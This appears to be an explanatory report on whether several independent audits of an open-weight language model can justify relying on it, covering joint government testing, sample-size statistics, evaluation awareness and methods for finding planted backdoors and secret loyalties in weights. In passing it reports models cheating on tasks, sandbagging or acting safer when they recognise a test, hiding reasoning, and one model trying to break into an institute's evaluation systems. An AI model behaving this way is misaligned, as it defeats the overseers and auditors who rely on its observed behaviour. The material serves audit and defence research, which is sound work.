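# Independent audits of open-weight AI models by several parties as a basis for trust

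## What an audit of an open-weight model is, and what trust in it would require

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone may download. The best-known examples are large language models, which take in text and often images and produce text or computer code. Developers in China, Europe and the United States publish strong models in this form. Publication allows an unusual kind of check, in which a government laboratory, a university group and a commercial testing firm can each examine the same file separately and report what they find, even if they distrust the developer and one another. If their reports agree, a buyer might have grounds for using the model without relying on the developer's claims. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on what "open", "audit" and "trust" mean, and people in the field use these terms loosely.

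### What a download contains and omits

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers questions and which requests it refuses. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a person who opens the weights file sees only numbers.

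An open-weight model can have a trillion weights, as does Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights fill about two terabytes, and even the compressed version that Mistral also published runs on four Nvidia data-centre chips.

A typical download includes the weights, a description of the network's layout, a table for splitting text into fragments, and code for running the model. It usually lacks the training data and training code. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, therefore prefer "open-weight" to the more common "open source" for most published models. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive. None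 of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI asks for.

A fully open model comes with its training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The American research institute Ai2 publishes its Olmo models this way, and a Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code. This material lets outsiders trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

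A download also omits, or cannot enforce, much of the protective software around a commercial chatbot, such as the filters companies often use to block harmful requests and answers. A developer can publish such filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. Auditors of the downloaded file are therefore examining the model alone.

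The usual alternative to releasing a model's weights is for the developer to keep them and sell access to the model as a vendor. Customers send text to the vendor's servers and receive a reply. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) describes how the vendor may change the model without documenting it, after which researchers cannot repeat an earlier study. Downloaded weights stay the same, so researchers can repeat a study on them, but the developer cannot recall or repair them as a vendor can with a model on its own servers.

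| What is possible | Vendor's service | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and read outputs | Yes, on the vendor's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Read and alter the weights | Only if the vendor allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Keep an unchanging copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect training data, training code and checkpoints | Only if the vendor allows it | Usually not | Yes |
| Repair or withdraw every copy | Yes, by the vendor | No | No |

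### What auditors do with the file

In an audit of a model, a party other than the developer examines the model against stated questions and produces a report that others can use. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues uses a looser definition that allows an organisation to audit itself, but a self-audit would not help a buyer who doubts the organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more demanding. They want auditors to examine whole companies, with access to internal documents, staff interviews and security practices as well as models. They distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses some property of a system, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim about it is true. An audit may combine the two.

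Their proposal concerns models whose weights the developer keeps private. They note that only part of it applies to open weights, because much of it is meant to get around barriers to access that publication often removes. Some of what the proposal offers is also lost, because auditors who have only the weights file can learn how the model behaves and something of how it works inside, but not whether the developer's managers overruled a safety team or what else the company knew when it published.

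How much an audit can reveal depends on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions or to try by hand to provoke a harmful answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system rather than its paperwork.

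White-box access is the ability to read and alter a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. According to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, it lets auditors calculate which small changes to an input would push the model hardest towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. Auditors can also study which internal components produce a behaviour, and can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to see whether a dangerous ability lies dormant in it. Their definition of white-box access excludes training data and the developer's methods, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure. The narrower definition suits open-weight models better, because anyone can download the weights but usually learns little about the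 training by doing so.

The central argument for auditing open models is that everyone has white-box access to them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that outside researchers can use this access to find bugs, biases and gaps between what a developer claims and what its model does. Z.AI, a Chinese company and one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes large open models and so has a stake in the argument. Bengio and colleagues more cautiously say that having more people study a model makes it more likely that someone will find its flaws, without guaranteeing it.

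### Relying on a model and trusting its makers

The word "trust" covers two attitudes, which the philosopher Annette Baier separated in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with no other shop keep buying there. They no longer trust, but they still rely, perhaps on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners or on the shopkeeper's wish to protect the profits. On Baier's account, to trust people is to rely on their good will towards oneself, while mere reliance can rest on habit, fear or self-interest.

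The difference shows when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours told the time by them. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

A user of a weights file is in the position of Kant's neighbours. The user counts on a regularity, and an audit is a way of finding out how far the regularity extends. Whether a model could itself bear anyone good or ill will is a question that auditors can leave open, since they need to establish only what it does and under what conditions. The people who made it are another matter. They could have trained the model to favour somebody, and kept quiet about it, and a customer who had trusted them could rightly feel betrayed. (How far a company, as opposed to the people in it, can be trustworthy is itself a philosophical problem. In a doctoral thesis on the subject, Clark (2024) holds that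 reliance dominates our dealings with businesses.)

So an audit of a file can support reliance on that file, but it gives at most indirect evidence of the developer's good will. A clean report, meaning that the auditors found no instance of the fault they looked for, is compatible with a developer who was willing to cheat but saw no advantage in it this time. A buyer who only wants to use the model may not care about the developer's motives.

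But the buyer still has to trust the auditors. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, Onora O'Neill argues that audit should be linked with trust only where it reveals trustworthiness or untrustworthiness, and so gives people reasons to place or refuse trust. Other people's confidence is no substitute for such reasons. O'Neill gives the example of a biscuit advertised on the grounds that its 50,000 buyers cannot be wrong, although they can be. A model's download count is equally weak evidence, and so is an auditor's endorsement if the auditor merely followed other auditors.

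A buyer should look for an auditor that is honest, competent, and reliable in both, the qualities O'Neill lists in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017). The same note warns that transparency only puts material into the public domain, and that the public often cannot understand or assess it. This applies strongly to open weights, because two terabytes of published numbers are unreadable. The audit report has to turn them into something a non-expert can act on, and it helps the people choosing a model very little if they cannot understand it.

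### Trust for what purpose

Baier treats trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another with some particular thing. A babysitter who repaints the nursery has overstepped that trust, even if the babysitter meant well. O'Neill likewise asks in which respects a person or institution is trustworthy, and doubts that anyone usually needs an overall verdict. People who rely on a model also rely on it for something in particular, which could be any of at least four separate things.

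A buyer may want to know that the model is capable. Test scores speak to that, and other laboratories can repeat the tests.

A second concern is whether the model refuses harmful requests. Auditors can check this on the published file, but the result covers only unaltered copies. Casper and colleagues describe how users can train the refusals away, and Tse and colleagues add that further training on harmless data can sometimes weaken them accidentally. An organisation might reasonably rely on its own copy to refuse harmful requests while knowing that someone else's copy may not.

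Another worry is that the model has a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. The buyer wants assurance that the model has no such loyalty, but anyone who planted one would have taken care to hide it.

Finally, the buyer may need the model not to change. A downloaded file meets this need nearly automatically. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions about a company's systems can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change, and a fixed file avoids the part of this problem that comes from changes to the model. However, different versions of a model can share a product name. Stanciuc reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 28% on a coding test when the company previewed it and 41% when the weights came out three weeks later, after additional training. An audit of the preview would therefore have covered a different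 model from the one released.

A clean report on one of these points is little or no evidence about the others, since a model can score very well on tests and still secretly act for someone its users don't know about.

### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on a model because several independent audits agree can be put as follows.

1. Outsiders can examine the same file.
2. The faults that matter can be found by examining it.
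3. The auditors do not all share the same errors or interests.
4. The file examined is the model people use.

If all four conditions hold, agreement among the auditors is a good reason to rely on the model for the purposes they examined without taking its developer's word. The agreement may be worth little if any one condition fails.

Suppose a health ministry wants a model to summarise patients' letters and draft replies. It intends to run the model on its own machines to keep medical records in the building, and the strongest candidate comes from a company in a country its government regards as a rival. The dilemma is realistic. Mozilla cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, showing that in August 2026 seven of the ten models that handled the most text there were open-weight models built in China. One service's traffic may not be typical, but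 Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) also observes that American researchers increasingly depend on open models from abroad. The ministry has no reason to count on the developer's good will and no staff who could examine the weights. It therefore asks three laboratories to audit the model, one in its own country, one in a neutral country and one run by a commercial firm, and all three report finding no problems.

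The laboratories and the ministry all have the same model file, so the developer cannot show the laboratories a well-behaved version and ship a different one to the ministry. It could have done so if the laboratories had reached the model only through its own servers. Sharing the same file also lets each laboratory rerun the others' tests.

The file might still contain a fault that no existing method can find. For example, the developer may have trained the model to play down complaints about one manufacturer's medicines, but only in letters that contain a certain phrase. Three clean reports give the ministry little more reason to trust the model than it had before, unless the laboratories' methods would probably have found a fault like this.

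Even if the methods are good enough in principle, all three laboratories might use the same published set of test questions. They would then all miss any problem those questions don't cover, and the second and third reports would add almost nothing to the first. Shared interests also make the additional reports less useful. For example, the laboratories might all depend on a government that wants the purchase to go ahead, or on one that wants it to fail.

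Whoever installs the model after an audit can easily choose the wrong file. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page, the main public catalogue of downloadable models, showed about 117,000 downloads for the official copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, and 1.38 million for a compressed copy made by a different group. Further down the page was a copy labelled "abliterated", the usual term for a model whose refusals somebody has removed. A contractor who installs the compressed copy because it fits the ministry's machines is using a file that none of the three laboratories examined.

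## Testing one model in several laboratories

If the ministry's three laboratories have all downloaded the right file, they will probably begin with a behavioural test. They will set the model tasks, record what it does and score the results. Black-box access is enough for this, and governments have practised such tests together since 2024. Even competent laboratories with identical weights often get different scores, and agreement between them is hard to interpret without knowing what causes these differences.

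### From a question to a score

Testers first have to turn a question such as "will this model help with fraud?" into tasks. They often borrow tasks from public collections, called benchmarks, which may not fit the question. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of governments set out to test agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. Few suitable benchmarks existed, so the group rewrote some questions meant for chatbots ("how can I do this") as orders ("do this for me").

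The tester then writes the prompt, the text that surrounds each task. It may include brief or detailed instructions, a few worked examples, and a request to reason step by step before answering. Next, the tester chooses the settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Another setting limits how many tokens the model can produce, and a low limit can cut it off before it reaches its answer.

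An agent also needs tools and a program that passes the agent's commands to them. Seah and colleagues wrote tools that only simulate their effects, so no money would move if an agent agreed to transfer stolen funds. This is sensible, but it makes the test less like real use.

Scoring is simple when each task has one right answer, because a short program can pick the final number out of the reply. Whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, so testers rely on human readers, keyword lists or a second language model. Which method they choose can determine the result. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording the context of harmful requests changed how often 35 open models complied. Scoring by keywords gave one significant effect in 140 comparisons, while scoring by a language model gave 21.

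Finally, the tester decides what to report, including how many runs to average and how much of the set-up to disclose. Two careful laboratories can choose differently at each of these steps without either making a mistake.

### Three governments test one Llama model

In the first joint trial, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their staff met weekly to compare notes. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the purpose of the trial was to learn about joint testing. The institutes knew that the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

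The GSM8K benchmark consists of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed for reasoning. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, which means its test set-up had caused more than half of its apparent errors.

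The institutes deliberately varied their prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored over nine points higher in its test than in the British team's.

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after alignment (% correct) | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
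| Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 | Four worked examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The SQuAD scores are all correct. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American figure is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting. For a dangerous ability, the second kind of figure matters more because an attacker will put effort into prompts.

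Joint testing helped in the GSM8K episode because the laboratories' disagreement exposed the fault. A laboratory working alone would have had little reason to doubt 89.9%. But if three laboratories align their methods by using the same questions, parsing and limits, the result is close to one laboratory running a test three times.

### Ten languages, and judges that disagree

Two larger exercises followed, which the network wrote up in January 2026. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which covered safety in ten languages. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. They translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise.

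Eight countries and the European Union took part, but they mostly divided the work. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated them in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin, to see whether a different computing environment would change the results. Most of the results therefore come from a single run in one laboratory. Institutes then each read replies in one to three languages and marked them as acceptable or not, and their marks overrode those of a language-model judge. A Kenyan reader can tell when a reply in Kiswahili is nonsense, which a second run could not show.

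Safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, with acceptability within about 10 to 15% of the English level. Jailbreak protection was the weakest. Vij and colleagues conclude that a machine judge shows promise but people still need to check it, especially where a reply mixes a warning with harmful advice. They don't disclose which result belongs to which model, so a buyer could learn something about multilingual testing from the paper but very little about a particular model such as Gemma 2.

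The next exercise measured the problem with judges. It tested agents in nine languages for fraud and for leaking sensitive information. Under the rules that Seah and colleagues set out, an agent given a malicious task passed only if it refused outright. If the task was harmless but a file contained a planted malicious instruction, the agent failed if it either obeyed the instruction or refused the task. Two judge models and human readers marked the same transcripts. According to the summary in *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one judge disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient, which is worse for an audit than being too strict because failures then go unreported.

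The agents also scored poorly when humans graded them. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. A few combinations of model and risk reached about 60 to 70%. The highest rates in the earlier exercise on conversation were about 99%, but the topics and models were different.

A separate set of tests, on cyberattacks, came closer to replication. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two benchmarks on two open models. They all started with ten attempts per task at a temperature of 0.7, then changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy and left the other's almost unchanged, while doubling the token limit to five million produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found that the models had run into faults in the virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could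 still be solved in other ways, but the scores may understate the models' abilities.

Such faults show up only if someone reads the transcripts. AISI describes another cyber test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. A score of zero would not have shown that the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

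### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

In July 2026, after these practice exercises, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), together assessed Kimi K3, a powerful new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23.

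One of the assessment's two parts was ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

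The other part was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks unaided if someone gives it a way in and tells it to. They add that the simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

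One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often the attack works. By the standard calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. But the result does show that the attack is possible for this model, which matters more for a warning about misuse.

The assessment has two gaps that limit how far a buyer can rely on it. The two institutes published one set of results, so an outsider can't tell whether they would have agreed if they had worked separately. They also tested the model before the weights were released, when the hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of tests. An early warning is valuable because nobody can recall the weights after release, but these tests aren't yet an audit of the published file. Someone still has to show that the file behaves like the model the institutes tested, and hosts may run the same file differently.

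### Four estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro

Several separate evaluations tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026. Each quantified how far it trailed the best American models, usually by finding an earlier model of similar ability and counting the months since that model's release.

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on how far the ability exceeds the difficulty. Fitting these values to all the results places every model on one scale, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as models only two months old.

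An error in running the model could have explained the difference, so CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the company's result. The disagreement came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the leading models on mathematics and science questions. It fell well behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, such as a private programming benchmark on which it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, which guards against the accusation that it picked tests to make the model look weak.

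On cyber tasks alone, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from November 2025 on 70 short tasks but did worse on simulated networks, where an attack requires long planning. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it covered fewer scenarios. Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber abilities were three to six months behind those of Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

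| Source of the estimate | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's data, as CAISI reads them | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Neo Research, in The Next Web | Cyber ability, against one rival model | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability of two open models, on short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them held back from the public | About 8 months |

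The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a model can be two months behind on the exam questions its developer prefers and eight months behind across a broader mixture. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, and different weights would give a different estimate. National interest may also influence an evaluator's choices, but these figures can be explained without it. None of the four measured how well a model summarises letters, which is what the ministry wants it to do.

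### What one clean test supports

Capability tests produce scores, whereas a search for faults often finds no failures. The assurance such a result gives depends first on the number of trials.

If a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and an auditor draws n inputs at random from the same population, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the corresponding limit is roughly 3/n. The multilingual exercise used 100 prompts on violent crime, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate of almost 3% in each language.

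Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test of 100,000 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million prompts. A ministry that uses the model to answer ten million letters a year should expect ten bad replies a year.

At the prices CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, running three million prompts of 1,000 tokens with answers of 500 would cost a little over $10,000. Marking the answers is harder, because people can't read three million of them. If a machine judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms while the auditor looks for about three real failures. A judge can also miss failures. If it overlooks a quarter of them, a clean result from 300 trials supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.3% instead of 1%. If it overlooks every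 instance of some subtle fault, the result supports no bound on that fault.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. Benchmark questions are not, since someone wrote them to cover a topic, often in English, and many are variations on one idea. Results on three hundred public questions about fraud are a poor guide to the failure rate on patients' letters. Random sampling is also unlikely to expose a backdoor, because random letters will almost never contain a trigger phrase that its maker chose to be rare. In both cases the auditor can at least work out what the sample left out. The problem is worse if the model behaves differently because it is being tested.

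### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model trained on a vast amount of text has probably seen many benchmark questions and much discussion of AI safety tests, so it may notice that a scenario is too neat or that a tool returns implausible data. It could then get a clean report in either of two ways that O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*: by underperforming to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or by acting more safely than it otherwise would.

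A small experiment on a closed model shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it used only one task.

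If recognition suppressed a fault that strongly throughout a test, an auditor would see only about a fifth of the failures that occur in use. Finding no failures in 300 trials would put the upper bound on the failure rate in use at about 5%, not 1%. If a model recognised every test and behaved perfectly in each, the results would set no upper bound on that rate. Running more of the same recognisable tests would not help, even in a second laboratory.

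Open models vary in how well they can tell tests from real use. Nayan and colleagues gave 37 of them, all with 32 billion weights or fewer, transcripts of conversations and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing earns 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Some were only reacting to layout. One of the stronger models dropped from 0.68 to 0.51 on prompts where test-like formatting no longer correlated with being a test.

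Model size had only a modest effect in the study by Nayan and colleagues, whereas *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, had found that evaluation awareness clearly increased with size across 15 models. Chaudhary and colleagues looked for the distinction in the models' internal activations, while Nayan and colleagues asked the models to state it, and a model can carry information that it fails to use in an answer.

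Larger open models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. Neo Research placed several in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web reports evaluation-awareness scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with nearly 80% for Anthropic's closed Claude 4.5 Opus. According to the article, the score is the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its responses. The article also says that DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised the fiction without consistently acting on it, so a model with a low score may still have recognised the test.

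The evidence is divided on whether models that notice a test act differently because of it. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research says that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased its covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness decreased it (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a grader would assess the response lowered their average compliance with harmful requests from 18% to 13%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly further, to 12%. Since both statements lowered compliance, these models may have been responding to anything that made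 the request seem serious, not just to being examined.

An auditor therefore needs to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, as well as whether it is aware. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model for not measuring this effect, and uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same whether or not a model believes it is being tested. Tests of a model with that property would show its normal behaviour even if it recognised every one. Without evidence of evaluation invariance, a report that finds no problems is hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

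Results from the newest closed models suggest that the problem will grow. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures, including that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. That figure measures suspicion and doesn't show that the model behaved differently in all those runs.

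Auditors usually detect such suspicion by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable too. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They can also solve harder problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. These are all closed models, but open models have been only months behind the closed frontier, so each year auditors should put less weight on finding no mention of a test in an open model's reasoning.

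The ministry's one good defence is to make the test the same as the work. It can feed the model real past letters, with names changed, through the software that staff will use, and have the laboratories mark the summaries. If nothing in the input distinguishes a test from normal use, the model can't detect the test. This works for a narrow, repetitive job. It is much harder for an agent with access to email and payments, because testers can't let it do real damage, and their simulated tools may reveal that it is being tested.

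An auditor with white-box access can also try to find and suppress a model's internal distinction between evaluation and ordinary use, then see whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this distinction in all six open-weight models it examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations during a test to suppress that recognition, and it acted as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave this way. Nayan and colleagues also changed models' behaviour by altering activations, but they concentrated this work on models with one and four billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of Mistral Large 4.

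## Searching the weights for hidden behaviour

Behavioural tests would probably miss the backdoor the health ministry fears, which would make a model play down complaints about one company's medicines when a letter contains a certain phrase. Auditors who hold the weights can also search them for such a fault. Researchers measure how well this works by planting faults in models and seeing whether people or programs that don't know about the faults can find them. Success rates range from zero to about 90%, depending mostly on the kind of fault and what the searchers already know.

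### How far questioning gets

A secretly loyal model's principal is the party it serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an AI company executive as possible principals. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Somebody noticed that habit, but a deliberately hidden loyalty would be harder to detect.

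Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how prior knowledge affects the detection of a hidden loyalty, using models that secretly favoured one politician. They tried five black-box techniques, which included asking the model outright, writing the first words of its answer, and letting it write both sides of the conversation. Each technique got 30 completions per model at each level of prior knowledge. The techniques detected nothing when the prompts assumed only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when they also drew on the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. When the prompts drew on the politician's identity, the most successful technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of completions, and several techniques still found nothing.

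That 17% is a share of single completions, about five in 30, so an auditor who had the right name would probably see the loyalty within a few dozen tries. Getting the name is harder. The ministry could list suspects, such as the developer's owners, its government and the larger drug companies, and have the laboratories test each one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* likewise argues that a specific principal gives defenders a starting point. But if the list leaves out the right name, this evidence suggests that the auditors would find nothing.

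These were small fine-tuned models, the largest with 32 billion weights. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, which they think may work better.

### What an auditor can do with the weights

An auditor who has the weights can record a model's activations for any input. The activations are as unreadable as the weights, so auditors need further tools to interpret them.

A probe is a small statistical classifier that the auditor trains on activations from two labelled groups of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. It then scores new inputs by which group they resemble. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes to detect when a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor, was misbehaving. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such techniques need prompts that set off the backdoor, and a real auditor doesn't have those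 prompts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's activations into a short list of "features" from a large learned dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, so a person or a language model can check the list for anything odd. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this method on models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, though the researchers already knew the trigger. Features that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch, so an auditor who finds a suspicious feature may still not know what it does.

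Two other tools turn activations into words. The logit lens takes the activations from a middle layer, applies the model's own final step to them, and returns the words the model would predict if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and describe them briefly in plain language.

In steering, the auditor measures how the model's activations differ between two contrasting prompts, adds that difference to the activations while the model is answering a question, and compares the result with the normal answer. A model steered towards honesty might admit something it would otherwise deny.

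Fine-tuning a model on a few example answers produces a slightly altered copy. If one or two examples are enough for the copy to score much higher on a task, the original may have been performing below its ability.

An auditor can also subtract the weights of a closely related model, usually the base model, from those of the model being audited. The difference shows which parts changed and sometimes suggests why. This method suits a compressed or modified copy of a well-known model, but it requires a related model that the auditor has reason to think is clean. If the original developer planted the fault early in training, the base model may contain it too, and the subtraction will cancel it out.

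### A public hunt in three very large models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find hidden triggers in three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Few people can run a model that size, so the firm provided a service that returned the models' answers and activations.

One entrant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, describes spending about a month on prompts and activations without solving any of the three models. On the last day, the entrant instead compared the models' weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3 and found that only parts of the attention mechanism had changed. In three early layers of one model, the changes lined up with tokens containing the letter O and full stops. The entrant gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested an explanation. When somebody sent the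 model being examined a bare grid of Os and dots, it started playing the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die by fixed rules. The same comparison gave the entrant nothing usable on the other two models.

Other entrants did no better on those two. According to Jane Street's results, as relayed by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people found the full trigger for the Game of Life model and nobody fully identified the others. About 15 solved a much smaller warm-up model. A funded laboratory could have run the models itself and searched for longer than the public contest's deadline allowed. But the entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, and they had a clean original for comparison.

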